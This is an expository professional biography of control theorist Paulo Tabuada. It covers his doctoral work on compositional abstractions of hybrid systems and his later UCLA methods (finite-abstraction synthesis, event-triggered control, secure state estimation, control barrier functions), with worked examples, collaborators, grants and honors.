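# Paulo Tabuada: a professional biography, from Lisbon to UCLA

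## How did Paulo Tabuada get from Lisbon to UCLA?

Paulo Tabuada is a Portuguese control theorist who studies how to design control software for physical machines so that engineers can prove the software is safe. According to his faculty page, *Paulo Tabuada*, he is the Vijay K. Dhir Professor of Engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and directs its Cyber-Physical Systems Laboratory.

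A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software controls a physical process through sensors and actuators. Examples are a car with cruise control and a room with a heater and a thermostat. The room's temperature changes continuously, while the heater switches between on and off in a single step. A mathematical model that combines continuous change with such discrete steps is a hybrid system.

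In his doctoral thesis, *Hierarchies and Compositional Abstractions of Hybrid Systems* (2002), Tabuada wrote out the thermostat model in full. Let x be the temperature. While the heater is off, dx/dt = −kx, so the room cools towards zero at a rate that depends on k, a constant for the room. While the heater is on, dx/dt = k(h − x), so the room warms towards h, which depends on the heater's strength. The heater switches off when x rises to an upper limit and on when x falls to a lower limit. Switching changes which equation applies but does not make the temperature jump.

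The switching rule is the controller, the part that decides from measurements what the actuators do. The specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do, is that x stays between the two limits. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a finished design meets its specification, and here the proof takes a few lines. Suppose the lower limit is above zero and the heater is strong enough that h is above the upper limit. A room that starts between the limits can then get out only by passing the upper one with the heater on or the lower one with the heater off, and at exactly those two points the heater switches over. (A room that starts out freezing breaks the specification for a while whatever the controller does, so a careful engineer would write the starting temperature into it.)

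In synthesis, the engineer instead starts from the specification and the two equations and computes the switching rule. If the method of computing the rule guarantees the specification, the design is correct by construction and needs no separate proof. The guarantee still depends on the equations describing the real room accurately, so it no longer applies if the room has an open window that they don't account for.

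The few-line proof does not work for machines more complicated than a heater. In Luke Muehlhauser's interview *Paulo Tabuada on program synthesis for cyber-physical systems*, Tabuada attributed this difficulty to two sets of techniques that are mostly incompatible. Control theorists analyse the physical parts with differential equations, which belong to continuous mathematics, while computer scientists analyse the software with finite-state models, which belong to discrete mathematics.

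### Lisbon and Pennsylvania

Tabuada comes from Lisbon, where he earned his first degree, a *licenciatura* in aerospace engineering, from Instituto Superior Técnico in 1998. That year he also won the Francisco de Holanda prize, which, according to the University of Maryland's *CDS Lecture Series*, the Portuguese science foundation gave for the best research project with an artistic or aesthetic component. He completed his doctorate in electrical and computer engineering in January 2002.

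The records credit that doctorate to different institutions, but they are compatible. Tabuada's official biography, for instance in the American Automatic Control Council's *Paulo Tabuada*, credits it to the Institute for Systems and Robotics, a "private" body with ties to Instituto Superior Técnico. The thesis title page names the Technical University of Lisbon and Instituto Superior Técnico, but not the institute. Instituto Superior Técnico was the university's school of engineering, and the university's rector presided over Tabuada's jury. The institute has been a research unit affiliated to the school since 1992, according to Instituto Superior Técnico's *Instituto de Sistemas e Robótica*, and ISR-Lisbon reported in 2015 that most of its researchers with doctorates were on the school's teaching staff. A student could therefore do the research at the institute and receive the degree through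 the school. Instituto Superior Técnico's *Pedro Lima's ex-Students*, a list kept by Tabuada's supervisor, describes several doctorates as done "at ISR/IST", which is probably the most accurate wording. "Private" presumably refers to the institute's legal status, since its sister institute in Coimbra, also founded in 1992, describes itself in ISR-UC's *About ISR* as a private, non-profit institution.

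Pedro Lima worked in the institute's robotics group. In his acknowledgments, Tabuada thanked Lima for enough "scientific freedom" to follow problems that sometimes led away from the research Lima had planned for the group. Those problems largely led him to George Pappas at the University of Pennsylvania. Pappas and various co-authors had already worked out how to simplify models of purely continuous systems, and Tabuada's thesis extends that work. As a doctoral student, Tabuada stayed at Pennsylvania several times to work with Pappas, whom he credited with teaching him some of the tricks of the trade and introducing him to several of the thesis topics.

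The two also published together. *Compositional Abstractions of Hybrid Control Systems* (Tabuada, Pappas and colleagues, 2001), a conference paper presented in Orlando with Lima among the co-authors, covered the thesis's main subject. A journal article with the same title followed, which Pennsylvania's repository lists as Tabuada and Lima (2004). Pappas also sat on the jury that examined the thesis. Tabuada held a postdoctoral post at Pennsylvania from January 2002, the date on the thesis's title page, until July 2003. His official biography does not name his host there, though Pappas is the obvious guess.

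### The thesis

By 2002 computers were running car engines, chemical plants and parts of air-traffic management, and Tabuada began his thesis by complaining that such applications had advanced faster than the theory. He wanted to know how engineers could ensure that these systems meet their specifications, and he considered two approaches especially promising. One was to build systems that satisfy their specifications "by construction", so that nobody has to prove that the final system meets its requirements. The other was to keep proving this, but to use the structure of large systems in the proofs. The idea that would win him his first big grant already appears on the second page of the introduction, although most of the thesis builds tools that both approaches need.

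The main tool is abstraction. An abstraction is a simpler model of a system that keeps the properties of interest and drops other detail. Take a cart on a straight track, which is one of Tabuada's examples in all but name. The full model has a position p and a velocity v, and the controller chooses the acceleration u:

dp/dt = v, dv/dt = u.

Removing the velocity from the state leaves dp/dt = v, where v is now a control input. An engineer can use this smaller model to decide how fast the cart should go at each position, then use those speeds as a specification for the acceleration in the full model.

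Tabuada required a pairing between the states of the original system and the states of the smaller model, or abstraction. If an original state s is paired with an abstract state a, and the original can move from s to s′, then the abstraction must be able to move from a to some a′ that is paired with s′. Applying this rule at each step gives every path of the original a counterpart in the abstraction, so every state the original can reach has a partner that the abstraction can reach. A proof of safety therefore carries over. If the abstraction cannot reach any partner of a collision state, the real system, or at least the full model of it, cannot collide.

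The pairing works in only one direction. The cart in the one-variable model can reverse its velocity instantly, which a real cart cannot, so a plan that succeeds on an abstraction may be impossible on the machine. This causes only some false alarms when engineers check safety, but it is a serious defect when they design a controller. For that they want the matching condition to hold both ways, a relation that computer scientists call bisimulation. Freedom from deadlock does not carry over automatically either, and Tabuada had to add further conditions to ensure it.

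During one of the Pennsylvania visits, Tabuada, Pappas and Lima worked on a case study for *Hybrid Abstractions* that shows how much detail can be removed from a model. In it, robots leave a headquarters for three emergency zones, and all four places are disks on a plane. The model of a single robot has five variables: two for position, and one each for heading, speed and rate of turn. But the planner who sends robots to the zones needs to know only when a robot crosses the edge of a disk. To preserve only those timings, Tabuada and his colleagues dropped speed and rate of turn, then heading, and inside each disk they reduced the model to a single number measuring distance from the center. The result was a hybrid system with five modes, one for each disk and one for the remaining territory.

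However, engineers build most large systems by connecting smaller ones. The central theorem of the thesis is that if each part has an abstraction, connecting those abstractions in the corresponding way gives an abstraction of the whole.

Joining the abstractions of two parts gives an abstraction of the whole because of how Tabuada modeled a connection. He started with every combination of the two parts' moves, then removed those that make no sense or that the connection rules out, such as those in which time passes for one part and stands still for the other. Each remaining joint move consists of one move by each part, and each of those has a match in that part's abstraction. Together, the two matches form a joint move of the abstractions. The connection between the abstractions allows this joint move because Tabuada defined it to allow the counterpart of everything the original connection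 allows. The joined abstractions can therefore match whatever the joined parts do, which is the condition for being an abstraction of the whole. The argument extends to any finite number of parts.

Simplifying the parts before joining them makes the problem much smaller. Suppose a system has ten parts with a hundred states each. The joined model has 100^10, or 10^20, states, which is too many to simplify directly. If each part is first reduced to five states, there are ten small problems to solve, and the joined model has 5^10 states, a little under ten million.

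Tabuada also tried the idea on robots that move in formation. In one example, three robots carry a hazardous load and three others escort them, each at a fixed distance from one of the carriers. One carrier moves like a unicycle and cannot slide sideways, while the other robots can move in any direction. If the unicycle follows another carrier, the formation is infeasible, because that carrier may move sideways. If the unicycle leads instead, the others can keep formation however it moves, and the abstraction of all six robots is just the model of the unicycle.

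Bisimulation, the two-way version, was harder to preserve when systems were connected. Tabuada gave a small counterexample in which two systems match each other in both directions, but no longer do so once corresponding moves are removed from both. He could fix this by requiring a one-to-one match between the remaining moves, but he called that condition very strong, and it leaves little room for simplification. This was a problem for design by construction, because a controller designed on the small model has to work on the large one. His closing list of open problems included similar gaps. It was not yet well understood when an abstraction of a purely continuous system is a bisimulation. He had a procedure for computing abstractions of hybrid systems, but had not yet found classes of systems for which a computer could carry it out unaided.

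### Notre Dame and the CAREER award

Tabuada went from Pennsylvania to the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, where he was an assistant professor for three years. In 2005 he received a Faculty Early Career Development (CAREER) award from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). According to a 2017 description by UT Austin, the program provides up to five years of funding to junior faculty who integrate research and education.

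Tabuada's project aimed to produce embedded control software that is correct by design, or correct by construction. Its abstract is on Grantome, a site that republishes public grant records, under award number 0446716. He planned to use *finite* abstractions of continuous systems. The one-variable model of the cart is simpler than the original but still has infinitely many positions. A finite abstraction has a limited number of states, like a computer program, so the same kind of model can describe both software and physics, and an algorithm can compute a controller from it. The methods for doing this date mostly from his years at UCLA.

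The specification was to cover software and hardware constraints as well as motion. Software on a real machine must meet deadlines while sharing its processor with other programs, and the hardware has limited power and speed. Engineers commonly design the control law first and deal with these constraints later, but Tabuada proposed to treat them together from the start. His stated hope was to reduce the need for testing and formal verification and to shorten development time for embedded software.

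Tabuada had teaching commitments at Notre Dame. He set up a new graduate course on the verification and synthesis of embedded control systems, and planned to publish the lecture notes so that other universities could start similar courses. He also promised to revise the laboratory part of the introductory course on electrical networks to give second-year students some practice in programming embedded systems.

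The recorded sum is $160,000, for 1 March 2005 to 30 September 2007, which looks small by comparison with a similar grant. UC Santa Cruz's *UCSC computer engineer receives National Science Foundation grant for research on embedded* (2002) reported a CAREER award of $430,000 over five years to Luca de Alfaro, who also worked on the design of embedded software. The most likely explanation is that Tabuada changed universities partway through. Grantome lists the identical abstract under a second award number, 0717188, which may be the rest of the grant, transferred when he moved to California, but that is a guess.

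He joined the engineering faculty at UCLA in 2006, according to UCLA (2015), and established the Cyber-Physical Systems Laboratory there. He continued working on the same subject after the move, and in February 2007 he gave a seminar at UC Santa Barbara titled *On Correct-by-Design Embedded Control Software* (2007).

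## What control methods has he helped develop at UCLA?

At UCLA, Tabuada turned the plan of his CAREER project into working methods, nearly always with co-authors. The most ambitious computes control software from a finite model of a machine. It requires that the machine have few variables and that its measurements be regular and not falsified. Each of his other main methods relaxes one of these requirements.

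### Synthesis from finite abstractions

In the heated room example, the engineer divides the temperature scale into cells one degree wide. The controller acts at regular intervals. Before the next reading, the temperature rises by one or two degrees if the heater is on and falls by one or two if it is off. The size of the change depends on draughts, the weather and the rounding to whole degrees, which the engineer groups together as "the environment". Control then becomes a game in which the controller chooses an action and the environment determines whether the temperature changes by one degree or two. The controller wins if the temperature never leaves the required band, whatever the environment does.

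An algorithm finds exactly the cells from which a controller can enforce safety. It starts with all the cells in the band and deletes every cell from which neither action is sure to lead to a remaining cell. Deleting one cell can make others fail this test, so the algorithm repeats it until no more cells fail.

With a band of 18 to 22 degrees, the algorithm deletes nothing. At 18, 19 or 20 degrees the controller heats, which takes the room to 22 at most, and at 21 or 22 it switches off, which takes the room to 19 at least. No controller can guarantee a band of 19 to 21. At 20 degrees, heating may take the room to 22 and switching off may take it to 18, so the algorithm deletes 20. It then deletes 19, because heating from there may lead to 20, and 21, because switching off from there may also lead to 20.

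That answer applies to the model, which uses fixed intervals. A thermostat that can switch at any instant could hold the narrower band, and so could a digital controller with short enough intervals and correspondingly small cells.

The harder task is to build a finite model that engineers can trust. In *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (2007), Pola, Girard and Tabuada laid a grid with spacing η over the machine's states and let the controller act every τ seconds, choosing from inputs spaced μ apart. For each grid point and input, a computer solves the differential equation over τ seconds and rounds the result to a nearby grid point, which gives a table of moves.

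Rounding introduces an error at every step, and the errors could pile up. Pola and colleagues prevented this by requiring incremental stability: two copies of the system that start in different states and receive the same input must draw together. The heated room qualifies, since under the same heating the difference between a warm room and a cool one shrinks as exp(−kt). Now suppose the real state is within ε of its grid point. Over one step that gap shrinks to at most β(ε, τ), while rounding the input adds at most γ(μ) and rounding the state at most η/2. If

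β(ε, τ) + γ(μ) + η/2 ≤ ε,

the gap is still no larger than ε at the end of the step, and therefore at the end of every later step.

Each move of the original system then has a match in the finite model, and vice versa, to within ε. This is an approximate version of bisimulation, the two-way matching from Tabuada's thesis. In his earlier work on finite models the matching ran one way, so failing to find a controller for the finite model did not rule out one for the original system. With two-way matching, a controller exists for the original system, up to the chosen precision, exactly when one exists for the finite model.

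They tested the method on a pendulum with a motor. For ε = 0.25 they needed only 25 states, made from five angles and five angular velocities, but about 20,000 possible torques. They specified a sequence of narrow and wide swings, and a simple search of the table found suitable torques. In simulation the pendulum was within 0.25 of the plan at all twelve readings, taken two seconds apart. That guarantee is loose, because the swings were only 0.4 and 0.8 radians wide, and it does not cover the time between readings. A smaller ε is always possible but requires more states.

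Without stability, the construction can fail. In the system dx/dt = x, any two starting points move apart exponentially, so two states that share a grid point eventually differ by more than any fixed ε. One workaround is to record every cell the state might reach and leave the choice to the environment, as in the heated room. Zamani, Pola, Mazo and Tabuada later published *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions*, which ESWEEK's *Tutorial 5* cites.

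Tabuada set out the theory in a book, *Verification and Control of Hybrid Systems: A Symbolic Approach* (2009). It became the basis of a workshop he ran with Girard and Pola, according to CyPhyLab's *cdc 2010 workshop*. In October 2009 his laboratory also released Pessoa, a software tool named after the Portuguese poet Fernando Pessoa. In *PESSOA*, Mazo, Davitian and Tabuada (2010) described how the tool reduces the design of control software to a problem about finite-state models. The controllers it produces are also finite-state machines, which engineers can readily turn into "bug-free code", according to CPS-VO's *PESSOA*. Here "bug-free" can only mean that the code meets its specification, which may be incomplete.

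Tabuada worked on walking robots with Jessy Grizzle at the University of Michigan and Aaron Ames, then at Texas A&M. Grizzle and Ames's two-legged robots walked well on flat ground but badly on uneven terrain. As Tabuada told Muehlhauser, the robots' programs were common-sense rules for responding to sensor readings, and nobody could predict how the rules would affect the robot's motion. A small change to a rule could produce completely different behavior. The three set out to replace the rules with a program synthesized using a finite abstraction of the robot, as a winning strategy in the game against the environment.

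One outcome was the paper *First steps toward formal controller synthesis for bipedal robots with experimental implementation*, which appears in MaRDI's catalogue entry for the PESSOA software. So the work got as far as an experiment, but the modest phrase "first steps" is probably fair.

The same project applied these techniques to cars, in collaboration with Toyota and Ford. Adaptive cruise control keeps a safe distance from the car in front, and lane keeping holds the car between the lane markers. A car's response to steering depends on its speed, which the cruise control keeps changing, so two controllers that are safe separately may not be safe together. Tabuada, Grizzle, Ames and Xiangru Xu addressed this problem in *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control*, which won a prize in 2019, according to CyPhyLab.

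The main limit of the method is the number of cells. With ten cells per variable, two variables give 100 cells and six give a million, and the computer has to work out the moves from each one. A robot with five joints, each with an angle and a speed, has ten variables and therefore ten billion cells.

### Event-triggered control

Pessoa's controllers act at fixed intervals, as most digital controllers do. The engineer has to choose an interval short enough for the worst case, so the processor keeps updating at that rate even when nothing is happening. In event-triggered control, the controller updates only when the state has changed enough to matter. Other researchers had proposed this before Tabuada published *Event-triggered real-time scheduling of stabilizing control tasks* in September 2007, which is listed in CyPhyLab's *Control and Real-Time Scheduling Codesign (NSF 0712502)*. His rule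 is to update when the difference between the last sample and the current state reaches a fixed fraction of the state.

Explaining why this is safe requires a Lyapunov function, a measure V of how far a system is from its target. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases along every path the controlled system can take. Energy often serves as V. For example, a swinging pendulum with friction loses energy until it hangs still.

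Consider a system with dx/dt = x + u, where the target is x = 0. Left alone, x grows. A controller that always knew x could set u = −2x, which gives dx/dt = −x and brings x down to zero. A digital controller knows only its last sample s, so it sets u = −2s. Writing the error as e = s − x, we get dx/dt = −x − 2e. With V = x²,

dV/dt = −2x² − 4xe.

The second term could increase V, but as long as the error is at most a quarter of x in size, that term is at most x², and V still falls at a rate of at least x².

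How long does a sample last? Between updates x = s(2 − exp(t)), and the error reaches a quarter of x when x has fallen to 0.8 of its sampled value. That takes about 0.18 seconds. (The rule is cautious here. The outdated sample actually drives x down faster than necessary, but the bound allows for errors in either direction.)

In this example the interval is always 0.18 seconds, whatever the sample, so updating on a fixed schedule would work just as well unless something disturbed the system. The benefit is clearer in nonlinear systems. Tabuada and his doctoral student Adolfo Anta found a scaling law for the intervals. For a system whose equations are purely cubic, it implies that halving the distance to the target makes the interval four times as long, so the controller updates less often as the system settles.

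Event triggering requires constant monitoring of the error. In *Exploiting isochrony in self-triggered control*, Anta and Tabuada (2010) noted that this takes dedicated hardware. They worked instead on self-triggered control, an idea they credited to Velasco and colleagues, in which the controller uses each sample to calculate when it will need the next one. For the simple system above, that calculation gives 0.18 seconds. For most nonlinear systems nobody can write down the exact answer, so Anta and Tabuada calculated a time that is never later than the event-triggered one. They grouped states that have the same interval and used the scaling law to get from one group to another. In their two examples, the calculated times hardly differed from the event-triggered ones.

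In an earlier paper, Anta and Tabuada also reported drastically lower processor use than with periodic control, without loss of stability. The drawback of self-triggering is that the controller cannot detect disturbances between samples. If a gust of wind hits the machine just after one sample, the controller will not respond until the next.

### Secure state estimation

Tabuada also studied false sensor measurements with Hamza Fawzi, then a master's student, and Suhas Diggavi, a colleague at UCLA. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012), they asked when an estimator can recover a machine's exact state even though an attacker controls some of its sensors or the links that carry their data. They let the false readings take any value. Their main assumptions were that the number of compromised sensors is limited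 and that the same ones stay compromised while the estimator works.

If two of five thermometers in a room give false readings, the correct temperature is still the only one that three thermometers report. With four thermometers, two may read 20 degrees and two 25, and there is no way to tell from the readings which pair is right. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a correct result when half the sensors are false.

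Fawzi and colleagues proved that an estimator can recover the state of a linear system despite q false sensors if and only if any two different states would eventually produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. When sensors measure different things, their total number alone therefore does not determine whether the estimator can recover the state.

Suppose the cart from Tabuada's thesis coasts along its track with three position sensors and two speed sensors. If two carts start at different places and move at the same speed, only the three position sensors give different readings for them. Protecting against q false sensors requires more than 2q sensors whose readings differ, so these five sensors protect against one false sensor, not two. But for almost all linear systems, in the mathematical sense of "almost all", the estimator can tolerate any number of false sensors below half.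 It needs no more rounds of readings than the system has variables.

The best possible estimator looks for the smallest set of sensors that, if false, would explain all the readings. This search is impractical for large systems because the number of sets to check grows too quickly. Fawzi and colleagues adapted a shortcut from the theory of error-correcting codes. Their estimator minimizes the total size of the disagreements between the readings and the estimated state, rather than the number of sensors that disagree. A computer can do this efficiently. For one round of readings from identical thermometers, this amounts to taking the median. The shortcut may tolerate fewer false sensors than the full search, since it can fail if a few sensors respond much more strongly than the rest.

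If any controller can stabilize the machine despite sensors that give false readings, then an estimator can recover the machine's state. Engineers can therefore build a resilient estimator first and attach an ordinary controller to it. These proofs assume an accurate model and no noise in the remaining sensors, conditions that no real machine meets. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) addressed noisy sensors.

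### Control barrier functions

The project with Grizzle and Ames also produced a way to guarantee safety without dividing the states into cells. It uses a control barrier function h, which is non-negative in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a robot near a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, required that

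dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. With α(h) = h, a robot 2 meters from the wall may approach at up to 2 meters per second, and at 0.5 meters it may approach at up to 0.5. The speed limit falls to zero at the wall, so the robot never hits it. Earlier researchers had used barrier functions too, but with conditions such as dh/dt ≥ 0, under which the robot could never move closer to the wall at all.

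The controller applies the condition by repeatedly solving a small optimization problem, a quadratic program, as the machine runs. A Lyapunov function represents the goal, such as reaching the driver's set speed. The program must satisfy the barrier condition but may relax the Lyapunov condition with a penalty. If the driver sets 110 kilometers per hour behind a truck doing 80, the car keeps its distance instead of reaching the set speed. Ames and colleagues applied this method to cruise control and lane keeping, with limits on acceleration and braking and a lead car that changes speed. Computation speed was not a serious concern because similar programs had already run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale cars.

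The condition also helps bring the machine back if a disturbance pushes it out of the safe set. Outside the set, h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and the controller has to make h rise. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, analyzed how far this protects a machine when the equations describing it are slightly wrong.

Engineers still have to find a suitable h, and distance alone often does not work. A car's controls act on its acceleration, not directly on its speed. Under the wall rule, a car moving at 20 meters per second, 20 meters from the wall, would have to brake at 20 meters per second squared, which is about twice the acceleration of gravity and more than ordinary tires allow. Ames and colleagues gave a general recipe for systems in which the controls act on h only indirectly, but it may fail when the controls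 have limits, a case they left open.

A robot can also stay safe but get stuck before reaching its goal. If an obstacle is in the way, the robot may stop at a point where the barrier condition exactly cancels the pull of the goal. Tabuada helped identify this problem in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020). "Asymptotically stable" means that a small push doesn't free the robot, because it drifts back to the same spot. Researchers have continued to study these unwanted resting points, and *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) cites several papers on them.

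Like the other methods, barrier functions need to know the state, and a real controller has only an estimate. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, dealt with this by making the condition stricter:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + ρ.

Here ρ is a safety margin that grows with how strongly the controls affect h. For a robot whose speed the controller sets directly, the margin is a constant, say 0.3. If the robot estimates that the wall is 2 meters away, it may now approach at no more than 1.7 meters per second. If the estimate is at most 0.3 meters too long, the allowed speed is no greater than the true distance, and the original guarantee holds. If the estimate is up to 0.5 meters too long, the robot may overshoot by up to 0.2 meters, so an engineer would draw the safety line at least that far in front of the wall.

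Nanayakkara and colleagues proved that, in general, with a well-chosen margin, small errors leave the safe set intact and larger ones, up to a point, enlarge it by a limited amount. The designer can build the controller without knowing the size of the error, but needs that size to calculate what the controller guarantees. If the controls have no limits, the designer can start from any ordinary barrier function.

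They tested the idea in a simulation of a robot in a corridor. The planned path swung outside the walls, and the estimate always made the robot look safer than it was. An ordinary barrier function failed with an error setting as small as 0.1. The new controllers kept the robot inside the corridor until the error passed a threshold that depended on the margin. In a second simulation, of a Segway, the new controller kept tilt and rotation within bounds, but the ordinary one did not.

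Large margins also had drawbacks. With the error at 0.1 and a large margin, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor instead of following its path. A very large margin can even weaken the guarantee, because the controller overreacts to tiny changes in the estimate. Nanayakkara and colleagues recommended starting with a small margin and increasing it gradually. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025), a companion paper, covers adapting such controllers while the robot is running.

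## Who has worked with him, and what positions and honors has he held?

### The laboratory

Rahal Nanayakkara, first author on the paper about barrier functions with uncertain measurements, is one of four doctoral students in Tabuada's Cyber-Physical Systems Laboratory. As of November 2026, the group also has one postdoctoral researcher, Matteo Marchi, who finished a doctorate there in 2025. The laboratory is part of UCLA's Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering, and its research is "at the intersection of computation, communication, and control", according to its website, CyPhyLab.

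The group was larger in about 2020, when CyPhyLab's roster listed eight doctoral students and one postdoc. Four of those students left in 2022.

Most of Tabuada's doctoral students go into industry. UCLA lists 13 former ones, not counting visitors, and nine of them work for companies, including Tesla, Amazon Robotics and the medical device maker Medtronic. The postdocs have more often become professors, six out of twelve so far. (Some entries are surely out of date, since the list still has a master's student who left in 2011 down as a doctoral student at Columbia.)

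Several former members worked on the methods described above. Giordano Pola, first author on the 2007 paper on finite models, is an associate professor at the University of L'Aquila in Italy. Manuel Mazo Jr., who worked on Pessoa, is an associate professor at Delft in the Netherlands, and Hamza Fawzi is a lecturer at Cambridge. Yasser Shoukry earned a doctorate at UCLA under Tabuada and Mani Srivastava, then did a joint postdoc with Tabuada, Pappas at Pennsylvania, and Sanjit Seshia at Berkeley. Shoukry is now an associate professor at UC Irvine.

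### Collaborators

In his early years at UCLA, Tabuada's main collaborator in computer science was Rupak Majumdar, who held posts at UCLA and a Max Planck institute. They co-chaired the 2009 meeting of Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control (HSCC), a conference on the subject of Tabuada's thesis, and supervised two postdocs together. According to CyPhyLab, the NSF funded two of their joint projects, one in 2009 on controller synthesis and one in 2010 on robustness. In 2010, they won the best paper award at EMSOFT, an embedded software conference, with Anta and Indranil Saha.

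Tabuada returned to robustness in an NSF project he led from 2016 to 2019. In the project's summary on CPS-VO, a robust system is one that deviates only modestly when something unforeseen happens and recovers once the disruption is over. Computer scientists already had a version of this idea in self-stabilizing algorithms, which return to correct operation by themselves after a fault. Control theorists had another in input-to-state stability, which limits how far a disturbance can push a system. In the system dx/dt = −x + d, for example, a disturbance d of at most 0.5 cannot keep x more than 0.5 from zero in the long run, and x returns to zero when the disturbance stops. Tabuada planned to combine the two, so that engineers could write robustness into a specification and synthesize software that achieves it.

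Jessy Grizzle and Aaron Ames provided robots for testing the theory. A decade before his work with Tabuada, Grizzle shared a 2002 prize from the IEEE Control Systems Society for a paper on stable walking in two-legged robots. Ames has since become one of Tabuada's most frequent co-authors, first on barrier functions and more recently on pure theory.

Tabuada worked on communication and security with two UCLA colleagues, Suhas Diggavi and Mani Srivastava. In September 2011 the NSF funded the three of them and the cryptographers Rafail Ostrovsky and Amit Sahai to establish the foundations of secure cyber-physical systems. Tabuada's work with Fawzi on false sensor readings dates from the same period. According to CyPhyLab, Tabuada, Diggavi and Srivastava joined an Army Research Laboratory alliance on the "Internet of Battlefield Things" in 2017, led by the University of Illinois. Tabuada and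 Srivastava also had an NSF project with Saman Zonouz at Rutgers on privacy when an outside service controls a device.

### The large joint projects

From 2012 Tabuada joined teams with much larger budgets than his CAREER award. Other universities led all four of the projects below.

| Project | Announced | Funder | Lead university | Money for the whole team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExCAPE | April 2012 | NSF | Pennsylvania | $10 million over five years |
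| SPARCS | October 2012 | DARPA | Pennsylvania | $4.8 million |
| Frontier award on control software | April 2013 | NSF | Michigan | $4 million |
| HyDDRA | April 2023 | Department of Defense | Illinois | No project figure; the program's average award was $7.1 million over five years |

These sums are a poor measure of the budget of Tabuada's own laboratory. Nine universities shared the ExCAPE money. An equal split would have given each about $220,000 a year, but such teams rarely split money equally.

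ExCAPE stands for Expeditions in Computer Augmented Program Engineering. Its leader, Rajeev Alur, told Penn Today (2012) that coding had not changed much in 20 to 30 years and was still slow, expensive and error-prone work for experts. The team wanted to make coding faster and more intuitive by having the computer do more of it. Tabuada's subject, control software, is only one kind of program, so it was a small part of the plan.

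SPARCS (Synthesis of Platform-aware Attack-Resilient Control Systems) was part of a program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on secure military vehicles and other systems. It is probably the work that UCLA described in 2015 as control software for unmanned ground and air vehicles that can withstand cyber and physical attacks.

The Frontier award was the closest to Tabuada's research program. It funded research on correct-by-construction control software, with car safety as an application, and Carnegie Mellon and Caltech were also partners. The subject, the date and Michigan's leading role all match his work with Grizzle and Ames on walking robots and cars, so the award almost certainly funded that work.

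### HyDDRA and the return to category theory

Tabuada is a principal investigator of HyDDRA (Hybrid Dynamics – Deconstruction and Aggregation), whose partners include Pennsylvania, Caltech and the Topos Institute, a research institute in Berkeley. In UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Engineering Professor Part of Multi-Institutional Initiative to Rebuild Hybrid Control Systems* (2023), he blamed the field's slow progress on the difficulty of reconciling a machine's physical parts with its software. The team would therefore "rebuild the theoretical foundations" with mathematics that few engineers know.

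Category theory describes objects through the maps between them instead of through what they are made of. Tabuada used it in his thesis and returned to it with Ames and Moeller in *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I* (2025). That paper extends the theory of Lyapunov functions, which are energy-like measures used to prove that a system is stable, meaning that if it starts near its target, it stays near it.

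The paper's main observation is that V is a map from a complicated system to the simplest stable one, a single non-negative number that never changes. Take a pendulum in state x, and let φ_t(x) be its state after time t. One can let the pendulum swing for time t and then compute V, or compute V first and let the unchanging number "run" for time t, which leaves it at V(x). V is a Lyapunov function if the first answer is never larger than the second:

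V(φ_t(x)) ≤ V(x).

V must also stay in proportion to the distance |x| from the target, in the loose sense that a(|x|) ≤ V(x) ≤ b(|x|) for two increasing functions a and b that are zero at zero. Stability then follows in one line:

a(|φ_t(x)|) ≤ V(φ_t(x)) ≤ V(x) ≤ b(|x|).

If the pendulum starts close to its target, the right-hand side is small, so the left-hand side is small at every later time and the pendulum stays close.

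This argument requires only times that can be added, a collection of states, measurements that can be compared with each other and with zero, and a distance between states, so x need not be a list of numbers and time need not be continuous. Ames and colleagues turned these requirements into axioms and proved the theorem for anything that satisfies them. The proof therefore covers both a room that cools continuously and a program that updates a number once an hour.

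They also proved the converse, that every stable system has a Lyapunov function, under a mild extra condition on the measurements. In the classical case, V(x) can be the greatest distance from the target that the system reaches after starting at x. This maximum cannot increase as the system moves, because starting later leaves less of the path to consider.

The theorem has a practical weakness, acknowledged in the paper. It assumes that φ, the complete set of solutions, is known, and anyone who knew all the solutions could check stability directly. Engineers use Lyapunov functions because they can check them from a system's equations without solving those equations. Ames, Mattenet and Moeller, working without Tabuada, addressed this weakness in *Categorical Lyapunov Stability II* (2025) by stating the condition in terms of the system's equations.

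The work fits HyDDRA's aim well. Its theorem covers both continuous and discrete time, but it does not yet provide a theory of machines that mix the two.

### Honors

In June 2009, Tabuada received the Donald P. Eckman Award, his first major prize after the CAREER award. The American Automatic Control Council gives the Eckman Award to an outstanding engineer in automatic control who is under 35 at the start of the year, for work done while living in the United States. The council's *AACC Awards for 2009* (2009) cites his "pioneering contributions in the design and implementation of hybrid and embedded control systems".

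The next two honors came from the Control Systems Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Anta and Tabuada's 2010 paper on self-triggered control, *To Sample or Not to Sample*, won the society's George S. Axelby Award in 2011. The award is for outstanding papers in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*. Tabuada's former postdoc Matthias Rungger shared the same award in 2019 for a paper on synthesizing controllers from finite models.

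In 2015 the IEEE Control Systems Society gave Tabuada the Antonio Ruberti Young Researcher Prize, which honors an Italian control theorist who became a European commissioner. The citation on the society's prize page is "For contributions to the analysis and design of cyber-physical systems". Candidates must be 40 or younger on 1 January of the year of nomination, so Tabuada was eligible. UCLA's announcement gave his age as 40 but incorrectly described the prize as one for researchers under 40. Pappas won the prize in 2010 and Ames in 2019.

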